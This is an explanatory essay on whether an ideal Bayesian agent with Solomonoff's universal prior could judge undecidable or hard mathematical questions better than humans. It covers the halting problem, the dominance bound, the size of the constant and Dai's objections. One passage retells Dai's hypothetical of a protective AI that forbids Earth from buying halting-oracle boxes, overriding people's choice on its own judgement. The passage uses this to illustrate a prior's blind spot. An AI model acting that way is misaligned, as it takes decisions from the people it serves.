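# Could a Bayesian agent with a universal prior judge undecidable or hard mathematical questions better than humans?

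## What the question means

A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner that assigns a probability to everything it is unsure about and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The rule does not determine the starting probabilities, called the prior, and agents with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all prediction problems, known as the universal prior. It gives some weight to every prediction method that a computer program could carry out, and more weight to those with shorter programs.

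An agent that reasons from this prior would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build one. It is still a very strong standard of comparison, because it learns to predict any sequence that a program can produce. Mathematicians hold opinions about statements that nobody has proved. For example, most of them expect Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) to be true, and many would bet on it. The question is whether the agent would judge such statements better than people do, as one might expect of an ideal reasoner.

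The question is disputed because the prior ranges over programs, and mathematics contains families of questions that no single program can answer in full. People prove that particular programs run forever, and they define numbers whose digits no program can print. To some people, this looks like an ability that the prior leaves out. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky 2015), a wiki entry on the theory, suggests otherwise, because the mixture it describes covers every computable method of prediction and so includes an exact copy of the reader. If human thought is a computation, the agent already draws on a mathematician's judgement. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether human thought is a computation, and also on which of two senses of "undecidable" is meant.

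### Four kinds of question

*Undecidable problems*, a survey by Poonen (2012), distinguishes the two senses of "undecidable". In one sense, an undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes/no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. In Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, the questions are whether each polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 33, has a solution in integers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program answers all of them correctly.

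In the other sense, "undecidable" describes a single statement relative to a list of axioms. For example, the continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis if ZFC is consistent. The hypothesis is therefore independent of ZFC, though a further axiom could settle it.

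Other questions are decidable but too hard to answer in practice. One example is whether the decimal digit of π in position 10^(10^100) is even. A short program that computes the digits of π in order would eventually find the answer, but no known method could reach that position on any physical computer. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

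Nobody yet knows whether an open conjecture is undecidable or just hard. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, use the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. Someone may prove or disprove that there are, or it may turn out that the usual axioms are not enough to do either.

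A single yes/no question can't be undecidable in the sense that applies to families. For example, either a program that just prints YES or one that just prints NO correctly answers whether there are infinitely many twin primes. An algorithm for the question therefore exists, as Poonen points out, even if nobody knows which program it is. The same is true of any finite list of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, notes that ν questions have 2^ν possible lists of answers (1,024 for ten questions), and that some program prints the correct one. Even an infinite family is decidable if all its members have the same answer, because a program that always prints YES or one that always prints NO will then be correct, as *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) notes. A family is undecidable only if it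 has infinitely many questions and no single program answers them all correctly.

On a single question, a lucky guess scores as well as an insight, so a fair comparison between an agent and a person requires many questions.

The two senses of "undecidable" are connected. Suppose that a computer program can list the axioms, and that whatever the axioms prove about members of the family is correct. If the axioms settled every member, a program could answer any question in the family by listing theorems until it found a proof or a refutation. No program can do this for an undecidable problem, so the axioms leave at least one member unsettled. In fact they leave infinitely many unsettled, since a program could store the answers to a finite list of exceptions. Poonen draws a consequence from this. Assume that ZFC is consistent and proves nothing false about integers. Then one could in principle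 write down a particular polynomial equation for which ZFC proves neither that it has an integer solution nor that it has none. The equation in fact has no integer solution, because if it had one, substituting the numbers and checking the arithmetic would prove it. So an independent sentence can have a definite answer, and people can know that answer if they assume something that the axioms do not prove.

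### The halting problem

All the undecidable problems in Poonen's survey go back to one about computer programs. Stating that problem requires an exact definition of a program, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following a fixed procedure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this thesis for general readers. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other machine given a description of it, much as an ordinary computer runs whatever software its owner loads.

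A halting question is whether a given program ever stops. Many conjectures can be put in this form. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

The halting problem is the family of all halting questions, and it is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu give a short proof. Suppose that some procedure decides halting. Then we can write a program q that takes the text of any program p as input and uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If p halts, q enters an endless loop; if p does not halt, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

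Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the proof above in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he asked which of them print digits without end. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, partly because he proved that a closely related problem, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable.

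Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of running can show that it never halts. The set of halting programs is computably enumerable, meaning that a program left running forever can print every member of the set and nothing else. Poonen describes one that works in rounds. In round 10, it runs programs 1 to 10 for ten steps each and lists any that halt within that time. In round 11, it adds program 11 and runs each program for eleven steps. Every halting program eventually appears on the list. A program that has not yet appeared may run forever or may need more rounds.

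A weaker kind of computation does cover the whole family. One program can start by guessing that another never halts, run it, and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and the final guess is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether the current guess is final. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that changes only finitely many times and settles on the correct value.

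Even this method fails for some families of questions. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints another digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes. Whether it prints digits forever is the sort of question Turing studied in 1936. That family of questions is strictly harder than the halting problem, and no guessing program settles on the right answer to every question in it.

### The universal prior and its predictions

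Solomonoff's theory deals with strings of bits. Bits arrive one at a time, the agent has seen the string x so far, and it has to give a probability that the next bit is 1. To define the prior, take a universal machine U and feed it random bits, one fair coin toss for each. The universal prior M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. As a formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), with the sum running over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

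A program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), the probability that n coin tosses produce it, so each extra bit halves the weight. "Minimal" means that the program would no longer print x if it lost its last bit. Solomonoff (2008) adds this condition in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* to prevent double counting. The programs need not halt, so one that prints 1s for ever counts towards every string of 1s.

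The agent predicts by conditioning on the string x it has seen so far. The probability that 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. M sums over infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with five programs is enough to show how this works.

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 00 | 111111… | 1/4 |
| 010 | 101010… | 1/8 |
| 0110 | 110110… | 1/16 |
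| 0111 | 11, then nothing more, though it keeps running | 1/16 |

Before any evidence, the chance of a 1 is 1/2, the combined weight of the last four programs. If the first bit is a 1, the program that prints 0s is ruled out. Three of the remaining four programs, with a combined weight of 3/8, print another 1, so the chance of a second 1 is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4. If the second bit is also a 1, the program for 111111… gives a third 1 a chance of 2/3, and the program for 110110… gives a 0 a chance of 1/6. The remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that has stopped printing. The real M has the same kind of gap, because M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff removes the gap by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, which in the toy case would give 4/5 and 1/5.

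To score forecasts like these, theorists commonly use log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1/1,024 gives 10. A forecaster who is certain has zero loss if right and infinite loss if wrong. Suppose that the third bit in the toy example is a 0. The agent has then given the three observed bits probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, so its losses are 1, about 0.42 and about 2.58 bits, which total 4 bits. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the general rule: the losses on a string x always add up to −log₂ M(x), which here is −log₂(1/16). Four bits is also the length of the program 0110. This is the only program still consistent with the observed bits, so the agent will have no further loss however long the sequence 110110… continues.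 The dominance bound generalises this: on every sequence, M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

The constant depends on the choice of U. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, there is a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints it. They consider such machines contrived and ask for a "natural" one, but admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The choice of U adds at most a fixed number of bits to the agent's total log loss over a long sequence, but it can make either answer more probable when the agent faces a single question without relevant earlier data.

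### How to put a mathematical question to the agent

M assigns probabilities to strings of bits, so Goldbach's conjecture must be encoded in such a string before the agent can judge it. Rathmanner and Hutter show the usual method, which is to write past questions and their answers in a row, x₁c₁x₂c₂…xₙcₙ, add a new question xₙ₊₁, and let the agent predict what follows. Solomonoff also uses pairs of questions and answers, in formal or ordinary language, but in his version the order of the pairs does not matter. *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI* (2013) has the broader aim of expressing most of the knowledge needed for problem solving as a probability distribution over solutions, given the problem.

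Halting questions and their answers can be encoded as a sequence of bits, with each program written as a block followed by 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. The agent reads a block, gives a probability for the next bit, and then sees that bit. If a program can generate the questions in order, they can be left out, leaving only the answers, a sequence of 0s and 1s that no program can print.

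Feedback means that the agent learns the true answer to each question before it gets the next one. Sterkenburg analyses the prediction of a sequence that grows one outcome at a time, where feedback is part of the set-up. An agent that has to answer a hundred questions without feedback is in a much worse position, and a result about one situation may not hold in the other.

The agent forecasts the next bit on the tape, and some person or process has to write that bit, so the agent is predicting the reported answer. This makes no difference if the reports are always true. But suppose the reporter runs each program for a million steps, then writes 1 if it has stopped and 0 otherwise. A fairly short program can do the same, so after enough examples the agent will predict these reports almost perfectly. For a program that halts at step 1,000,001, it will be nearly certain of a 0, which correctly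 predicts the report but is wrong about whether the program halts. If the reporter instead skips every program that has not stopped, it writes only 1s, and the agent learns to expect a 1 every time. If a panel of mathematicians provides the answers, the agent learns to predict what the panel will say, including any mistakes its members share.

An agent's record on easy questions is an uncertain guide to how it would do on hard ones. Solomonoff imagines a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, and then gets questions about linguistics. Its errors go up again, because a rule that covers both subjects has a much longer description than a rule for algebra alone. Something similar could happen if the agent trained on programs that stop within seconds and then had to judge one that encodes Goldbach's conjecture. How badly it would do depends on how much longer the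 rule must be to cover the new questions too.

For many questions no report ever comes. Running a program that never halts cannot establish that it never halts, so a truthful 0 has to rest on a proof. By an argument that Poonen gives, any sound list of axioms that a program can generate leaves infinitely many halting questions without one. The report on the distant digit of π would require a computation that no physical machine could finish. The continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, and no computation would settle it. In all these cases the agent and a person can still give probabilities, but there is no outcome to score them against. Comparing the two on the whole halting problem requires imagining a halting oracle, a device that answers every halting question correctly, and using its answers as the answer bits.

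The answer also depends on which agent is meant, because "Solomonoff induction" can refer to two different things. The exact agent has the true values of M, and no computer can implement it. A computer can run more and more programs for more and more steps, which gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value without exceeding it, but it cannot compute how far below the true value they still are. The prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can fall as well as rise while both estimates are rising. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are therefore limit-computable at best. A machine that must answer by a deadline has to use the estimates it has by then. It is an approximating agent, a computable predictor with limited time and memory, and the theorem about the halting problem applies to it as it does to every program. The exact agent is not a program, so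 the theorem alone does not rule out that it answers every halting question correctly.

The table for the toy machine shows that program 0111 prints nothing after two 1s. The exact agent knows such facts about every program. The difficulty arises for an approximating agent. If it ran each program for a million steps, it would see 0111 stop printing but would have to guess whether more output would follow.

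## The case that the universal agent cannot lose to a human

The main argument in the agent's favour is that its mixture of predictors already includes the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, made this argument to the computer engineer Wei Dai in an online discussion in May 2009. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, had objected that the universal prior assumes the universe is computable, which may be false. Yudkowsky replied that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution that someone could apply to the universe, and that this does not require the universe itself to be computable. If a person's reasoning is a computation, the mixture includes it, even when the person is thinking about something that no program can compute. Dai agreed the next day that a computable human could not beat the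 universal distribution in a prediction game, though he was less sure about a human who could use uncomputable physics.

Suppose a mathematician is judging whether a program halts. She reads the code, looks for loops, attempts a proof, remembers similar programs and ends up with a probability of, say, 90%. If this process is a computation, some other program goes through the same steps and arrives at the same number. The theorem that no program solves the halting problem does not rule out such a program, because it only has to be right as often as she is.

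The mixture also includes every bad reasoner, so including a good one proves little by itself. The argument depends on how much weight the good one starts with and how quickly it gains more, which the dominance bound makes exact.

### The dominance bound and its proof

Let P be any computable predictor, and let P(x) be the probability it assigns to a string x, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each bit in turn. Let K be the number of bits needed to describe P to the universal machine U, in a form that marks its own end. Then K is the constant in the bound, so M's total log loss on every string x is at most P's plus K.

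The proof is short. When U reads random bits, the chance that the first K of them happen to spell out the description of P is 2^(−K). If they do, U can use the random bits that follow to draw an output with the probabilities that P gives, and that output begins with x with probability P(x). This is only one of the ways in which U can come to print x, and M(x) counts them all, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × P(x).

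Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K.

These are the two total log losses, so this is the bound. Sterkenburg proves it in the same way for any weighted mixture of predictors, where the constant is −log₂ of the predictor's initial weight. Rescaling M can only raise the probability of the bit that occurs, so the bound still holds.

For example, suppose K is 10 and P loses half a bit per question over 1,000 questions. P has then given the full list of correct answers a probability of 2^(−500). M has given it at least 2^(−510), so M has lost at most 510 bits, compared with P's 500. After a million questions, M's total loss is still at most 10 bits more than P's.

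The proof holds for any individual string x, whether or not a program produced it. Yudkowsky stressed this when the discussion resumed in June 2009, writing that the guarantee holds "whether the environment is computable or not". It therefore applies to the answers to halting questions, although no program can print them all. A computable human can't get more than K bits ahead on any sequence. However, the guarantee is for log loss, and Dai described games scored by correct guesses or by payoffs in which the agent falls behind without limit.

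The argument also holds if a mathematician's forecasts depend partly on chance events in the brain, provided the probabilities of those events are computable. A program can then average the forecasts over those events, and the averaged forecast's log loss is never greater than the mathematician's average loss.

Comparing M with a human is more complicated if questions and answers share one tape. M then has to predict both, and the bound covers its loss on the whole tape, while a human who only answers incurs no loss for failing to predict the questions. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as one where every second bit repeats the bit before it and the rest are arbitrary. It proves that the rescaled M eventually predicts the rule-governed bits with probability approaching 1, and that M without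 rescaling can fail to. It leaves open what happens if the rule fixes only the probabilities of the answers. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) settles that question for a variant of the agent with access to a special kind of oracle, but not for the ordinary agent.

Eventual success is weaker than a constant bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that a constant bound on the answers alone can fail. Even if the right answer is always 0, on some lists of questions the total probability that the rescaled M gives to wrong answers grows without limit. It grows slowly, at most about as fast as the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length, apart from smaller factors. But a person who always answers 0 has no loss, so on these lists M falls behind that person by more than any fixed constant.

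A small change to the agent removes the problem. The machine receives the questions on a separate tape, and its random program only has to print the answers, each of which may depend on the questions so far. Bauwens and Kuznetsov call the resulting prior online algorithmic probability. The same proof still establishes the dominance bound, with the loss counted on the answers alone. This is the natural version of the agent to compare with a human who is given a question and asked for a probability.

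### Predictors as methods of reasoning

Dai's original objection treats the programs in the mixture as possible worlds. On that view, the agent does well because one of the programs is the process that generates the data. This assumes that the process is computable, which is hard to assess. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

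Sterkenburg then sets out a defence that treats the programs as methods of prediction instead. Whatever nature is like, the methods that people can develop are plausibly limited to what a program can carry out. The agent needs only one of its programs to predict well, even if none of them is a true description of the world. If none predicts well, no computable rival does either. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. The exact agent is uncomputable, so it is not itself one of the prediction methods that a program can carry out.

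A coin shows the difference between the two views. Suppose its chance of landing heads is a number whose digits no program can print. Every program in the mixture that states an exact chance of heads is wrong, but a person can predict the tosses well by estimating the chance from the results so far. One such rule says that after h heads in n tosses, the next toss is heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 2/3 after 7 heads in 10. A rule of this kind typically loses about half of log₂ n more bits than someone who knows the exact chance, or about 10 bits over a million tosses. The rule is short and computable, so M loses at most a constant number of bits more than the rule does. Hutter (2007) proves this in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* for every computable mixture predictor, even if the process generating the data is uncomputable.

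We can therefore picture the agent as a panel of forecasters whose weights change with their results. After each answer, the agent multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the answer, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted forecasters give "halts" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the program halts, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. Computer scientists call this kind of scheme multiplicative weights. According to a reply posted under *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, an online discussion of the theory, Solomonoff induction does only a constant worse than multiplicative weights over all computable predictors.

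Treating the programs in the mixture as methods rather than possible worlds helps considerably with halting questions. No program in the mixture prints all the right answers, so every one would be false as a possible world, but many are useful as methods. One might recognise programs without loops, which always stop. Another might recognise a loop that has no exit, and another might search for a proof for a million years before answering. The agent shifts its weight towards whichever methods have best forecast the reported answers.

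### Where the agent does better

On a decidable family of questions with feedback, the agent has a much stronger guarantee than merely matching a human. If a program of k bits answers every question in the family correctly, that program has no log loss, so the dominance bound limits the agent's total loss to about k bits, however many questions follow.

In the panel picture, the deciding program starts with a weight of about 2^(−k). When the agent gives the right answer probability q, the program's share of the total weight grows by a factor of 1/q, because the program gave that answer probability 1. If q is 1/2, the share doubles and the agent loses one bit. The share can never exceed 1, so it can double at most about k times, and the agent can lose at most about k bits.

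Bauwens and Kuznetsov state a version of this for questions in any order. With the questions on a separate tape, the total probability that the agent gives to wrong answers is at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k, plus a constant. Their proof also covers log loss and places no limit on the deciding program's running time. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to answer one question therefore gives the same bound as a fast one of the same length.

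For example, the questions could be whether the number of twin-prime pairs below 10ⁿ is odd, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are 2 pairs below 10, 8 below 100, 35 below 1,000 and 205 below 10,000, so the answers begin no, no, yes, yes. A program that tests every number in turn and counts the pairs would eventually answer any of these questions. Suppose that its length plus the other constants in the bound comes to 300 bits. Suppose also that mathematicians can compute the first 20 answers. Beyond that they can only estimate the number of pairs, which doesn't tell them whether it is odd, so they give each answer a probability of 50% and lose 1 bit per question.

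After 320 questions the mathematicians have lost 300 bits, the most the agent can ever lose. After 1,000 questions they have lost 980 bits, and the agent is at least 680 bits ahead. Its lead grows without limit if the questions continue. But the mathematicians may be ahead early on, because they understand the question and have the first 20 answers right, while an agent with no other evidence has to infer the question from the answers.

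This advantage comes from computing power. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the same count and would have no loss. A mathematician already knows everything in the 300-bit program and could write it in a few minutes. The program helps the agent because M takes account of everything that programs print, however long they take.

The feedback also couldn't be provided in practice once n is large, because no physical machine could count the pairs below 10^100. The distant digit of π has the same problem. A more realistic test would use a family of questions that each take a large computer a week to answer. The reporter could then supply the true answers, while a human without the computer would still have to guess.

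Feedback can eventually stop, at least if a program can generate the questions in order. Hutter shows that on any computable sequence, the probability that a mixture of this kind gives to the entire rest of the sequence approaches 1. After enough twin-prime answers, the agent could answer all the remaining questions without further feedback and be almost certain of getting every one right. The theorem doesn't give the number of answers needed.

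### How large the constant is

No program decides the halting problem as a whole, so the agent's loss is compared with the human's loss plus K instead. How useful this comparison is depends on the size of K.

Suppose a human averages 0.5 bits of loss per question. After n questions she has lost 0.5n bits, and the bound limits the agent's loss to 0.5n + K bits. Someone who always says 50% loses n bits. The agent's limit is lower than that only if n is greater than 2K.

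| Length K of the human's description | Questions needed (2K) | Time at one question per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| 10⁹ bits | 2 × 10⁹ | 63 years |
| 10¹⁵ bits | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 63 million years |

Nobody knows K for a mathematician. If a description had to record 10^14 connections between brain cells at ten bits each, K would be 10^15, and the bound would be useless for any contest that a human could finish. After a million questions, for example, the human would have lost 500,000 bits, but the agent would be guaranteed only to lose no more than about the million bits that the coin-tosser loses. It has that guarantee because "always say 50%" is a very short program. The agent could therefore do no better than chance for the entire contest without violating the bound.

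This is a worst case in two respects. First, K is the length of the shortest program that gives the same forecasts as the mathematician. That program need not simulate her brain, and can leave out everything about her that never affects her judgement of halting questions. Second, the agent also draws on every other program in the mixture, and a much shorter one may predict nearly as well as she does. But neither point shows how small K is or how much the other programs help, so for a contest of realistic length the argument needs another reason to think K is small.

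### What shared evidence does to the constant

The calculation so far compares an agent that has seen no evidence with a mathematician who has read textbooks, run programs and watched other people's conjectures succeed or fail. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same evidence, y, before the questions begin.

Hutter describes two ways to do this. One is to put y on an extra tape that the universal machine can read, so that K becomes the length of the shortest description of the mathematician for a machine that already has y. This description can refer to her textbooks instead of repeating them, so it only needs to specify how she learns and reasons. The other is to place y at the start of the sequence and let the agent predict it like any other data.

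With the second method, the effect on the constant follows from the dominance bound. Over y and the questions together, the agent can lose at most K bits more than the program that copies the mathematician. If it has already lost D bits more than that program on y, it can lose at most K − D more on the questions, and D may already be most of K. The K − D bound holds on every sequence, including the halting answers. If the copy predicted y worse than the agent did, D is negative and the bound is larger than K.

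Hutter illustrates the effect with a long series of identical pictures, each of which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on the agent's total errors is then about a million, which is useless for estimating its errors after the first picture. A bound that takes the first picture into account allows only a handful of further errors. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* proves such bounds for data from computable sources. They depend on how much remains to be described once the past is known.

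The most direct evidence would be the mathematician's own forecasts. If each question came with her stated probability, a program that repeats it might be 50 bits long. In the example above, the agent would then be guaranteed to beat coin-tossing after 100 questions. This would show that the agent can make good use of an expert's work, but not that it could have managed without it.

Between these extremes, the size of K is an open empirical question. A library of mathematics would plausibly make the description of a mathematician much shorter, since the library contains much of what distinguishes her from other people. But nobody has measured how long the remaining description would be, and if it were still a billion bits, the second row of the table would apply.

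### How the choice of machine moves the constant

K also depends on the universal machine, and it can be made as small or as large as one likes. Suppose the mathematician's description takes 1,000 bits on a machine U. Another machine, W, has a copy of her predictor built in. W runs that copy if its input starts with a 1, and passes the rest of the input to U if it starts with a 0. W is universal because it can still run everything that U can. On W, the mathematician's description takes one bit and gets half of the total weight, so an agent based on W can never fall more than one bit behind her.

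It is just as easy to make the mathematician's description longer. A machine that ignores its input unless the input begins with a million 0s, and then behaves like U on the rest, is also universal. On this machine, the description can take 1,001,000 bits. We could also build a machine in the style of W around a hopeless predictor and give that predictor half of the weight. The dominance bound holds for all these machines, but it gives a specific number of bits only after someone chooses one.

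Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, a program that translates one machine's language into another's. He again proposes supplying background knowledge. If the sequence starts with all our scientific knowledge, it is much longer than any reasonable compiler, and the choice between reasonable machines matters less.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a similar reply, that priors based on different machines give predictions that differ at first but converge as data accumulate. This is less reassuring for halting questions than for ordinary science, because the convergence results are about data from computable sources. They don't guarantee that two exact agents with different machines would eventually agree about which programs halt. Sterkenburg points out that for each pair of such agents, there are sequences on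 which their predictions never converge.

### From "never much worse" to "better"

The dominance bound proves that the exact agent's total log loss exceeds a computable human's by at most K bits. For the agent to do better than the human, some other program must beat the human by more bits than that program's own length. The bound applies to every computable predictor at once, so the agent's loss is at most the smallest sum of loss and length among them.

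Such a program could exploit a mathematician's overconfidence, but probably not for long, because the contest gives her feedback. Suppose she keeps saying 99% and is right 90% of the time. She loses about 0.68 bits per question on average, and would lose about 0.47 if she said 90% instead. A program that copies her but makes this correction gains about 0.21 bits per question. If the copy and the correction together take 1,050 bits, the agent is sure to be ahead after about 5,000 questions. But long before then she would probably have noticed that one in ten of her near-certainties was wrong, and the agent stops gaining on her once she corrects herself.

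The argument therefore needs a weakness that feedback can't correct, such as a shortage of computing time. A predictor could run the program in question for 10^(10^100) steps. If the program stops within that time, the predictor forecasts "halts" with certainty. Otherwise, it gives the forecast the mathematician would have given. This takes an absurdly long time but always finishes, so the predictor is computable, and its description might be only 100 bits longer than the mathematician's. Its loss is never greater than hers on any question, and it is smaller whenever a program stops within the limit and she wasn't certain that it would.

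This predictor gives the agent a lead on halting questions if enough of them are about programs of that kind. Suppose one question in a hundred is about a program that stops within the limit but too late for anyone to see it stop, and the human loses 3 bits on each because she gives "halts" a probability of 1/8. The gain averages 0.03 bits per question. With K at 1,000 bits, the agent is sure to be ahead after about 37,000 questions, and its lead keeps growing. The gain disappears if she can prove that those programs stop. It also disappears if every program on the list either stops within a second or runs forever, and she has a computer to run each one for a second.

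## The case that humans can believe in things the prior rules out

The dominance bound limits how much better a computable human can be than the agent at predicting what comes next. But people also have beliefs about what exists, and they could come to believe in an object that no program can imitate. If no evidence, however strong, could lead the agent to share that belief, people seem to do better than the agent in this respect.

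Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, uses a story to show that humans can believe in things the universal prior rules out. Aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They also claim to make halting oracles, in the form of black boxes that take one question an hour and that nobody may open. They give Earth a free sample and offer to sell more. The best human scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it, and many people are ready to believe the aliens and buy boxes. However, an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons from the universal prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability, so it attributes the sample's correct answers to chance.

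Logicians had imagined such devices before. In a 1958 textbook, Martin Davis asked how we could rule out someone presenting us with one. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Ord (2004) quotes a message in which Davis repeats the question and warns of conceptual problems in understanding what it would mean. In *Crystal Ball Theory*, Friedman (2004) imagines aliens leaving a crystal ball and a keyboard in the Nevada desert, with a shield that destroys the contents if anyone breaks it.

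The zero in Dai's story matters because Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities. Suppose a person gives the aliens' claim a probability of one in a million and thinks a fake box would be right half the time. Each correct answer doubles the claim's odds, so she gives it slightly more than 50% after 20 correct answers and about 99.9% after 30. An agent that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of correct answers.

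The agent could explain the correct answers without attributing them to luck. A program with a stored table can produce any finite list of answers, so as correct answers accumulated, the agent would favour explanations in which the box contains a table or a very fast computer. It would still reject the explanation that most people in the story accept.

### Why a stronger prior has the same gap

Letting the programs in the mixture consult a halting oracle would partly repair the prior, because a world that contains the aliens' box would then have a finite description and get some weight. But the self-referential proof that no program decides halting also shows that no program with a halting oracle can decide which programs with a halting oracle halt. If the aliens came back with a box for this harder problem, the new prior would give it zero probability. A prior based on the second box would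 leave out a third, and so on without end.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping this hierarchy by measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in a formal set theory, rather than by its shortest program. Each description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n symbols, adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. Set theory can define the halting problem and all the harder problems that the stronger boxes would solve, so each of those boxes gets some weight.

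This prior would depend on the answers to questions that nobody knows how to settle. In a discussion under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list Dai had published by June 2012, someone asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". Dai suggested that it should add weight to whichever number it describes, even though we can't tell which. If the hypothesis has a definite answer, an agent with the prior's exact values would therefore have that answer built into its weights. Dai compared the difficulty of using such a prior with that of using M, whose exact values also can't be computed.

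However, even the set-theoretic prior gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory.

### The argument from Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. We number the language's sentences and assume it contains a formula True(n) that holds exactly when sentence n is true. If the language can express arithmetic, we can construct a sentence, numbered k, that amounts to "True(k) does not hold". That sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction, so the language has no such formula.

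Dai applies this to any prior that weights possible worlds by their descriptions in some formal language. Such a prior gives a world positive weight only if the language can describe it. The language cannot describe a device that takes any of its sentences and correctly reports whether it is true. A full description would specify which sentences the device marks as true, which would define truth for the language, and Tarski's theorem shows that the language contains no such definition. The prior therefore gives the device zero probability, and no test can change this. Dai thinks people would give it a small positive probability.

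We could move to a richer language that defines truth for the old one. The prior would then cover the device, but the richer language can't define truth for its own sentences, so we can repeat the argument with a new device.

One commenter objected that zero is the right probability. If the device could answer every question about the universe, we could ask it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be wrong. Dai replied that his device only answers questions about a fixed logical system. Describing the universe that contains the device takes a richer language, and part of a rich universe can answer questions about something simpler without contradiction.

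Dai also wanted either a method of induction that, for any formal language, gives nonzero probability to a device that decides truth in that language, or a principled reason to give such devices zero probability. The reply was that "any formal language" must range over some collection of languages, and no language in the collection can define truth for all of them together. If so, no prior we could write in one of those languages would meet Dai's first demand. A person who encountered the device could invent a word for it, whereas the agent's hypotheses are fixed from the start. But if the way the person invents and uses words is a computation, the mixture of prediction methods already includes it.

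### The argument from Berry's paradox

Dai's other general argument adapts Berry's paradox and doesn't depend on a definition of truth. The paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". That phrase has ten words, so it seems to define a number that has no definition that short.

The adapted paradox starts with any probability distribution P over the positive integers and a very low threshold. Because the probabilities add up to 1, only finitely many integers can have a probability at or above the threshold, so there is a smallest integer x whose probability is below it. For example, if P(n) is 2^(−n) and the threshold is 1/1,000, then x is 10, because P(9) is 1/512 and P(10) is 1/1,024.

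Dai's threshold is 1/(3↑↑↑3), where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Because the arrow notation is short, x can be described briefly as the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3). A prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than that, but P does not, so P is not truly universal. Since P could be any distribution, it seems that no truly universal prior exists.

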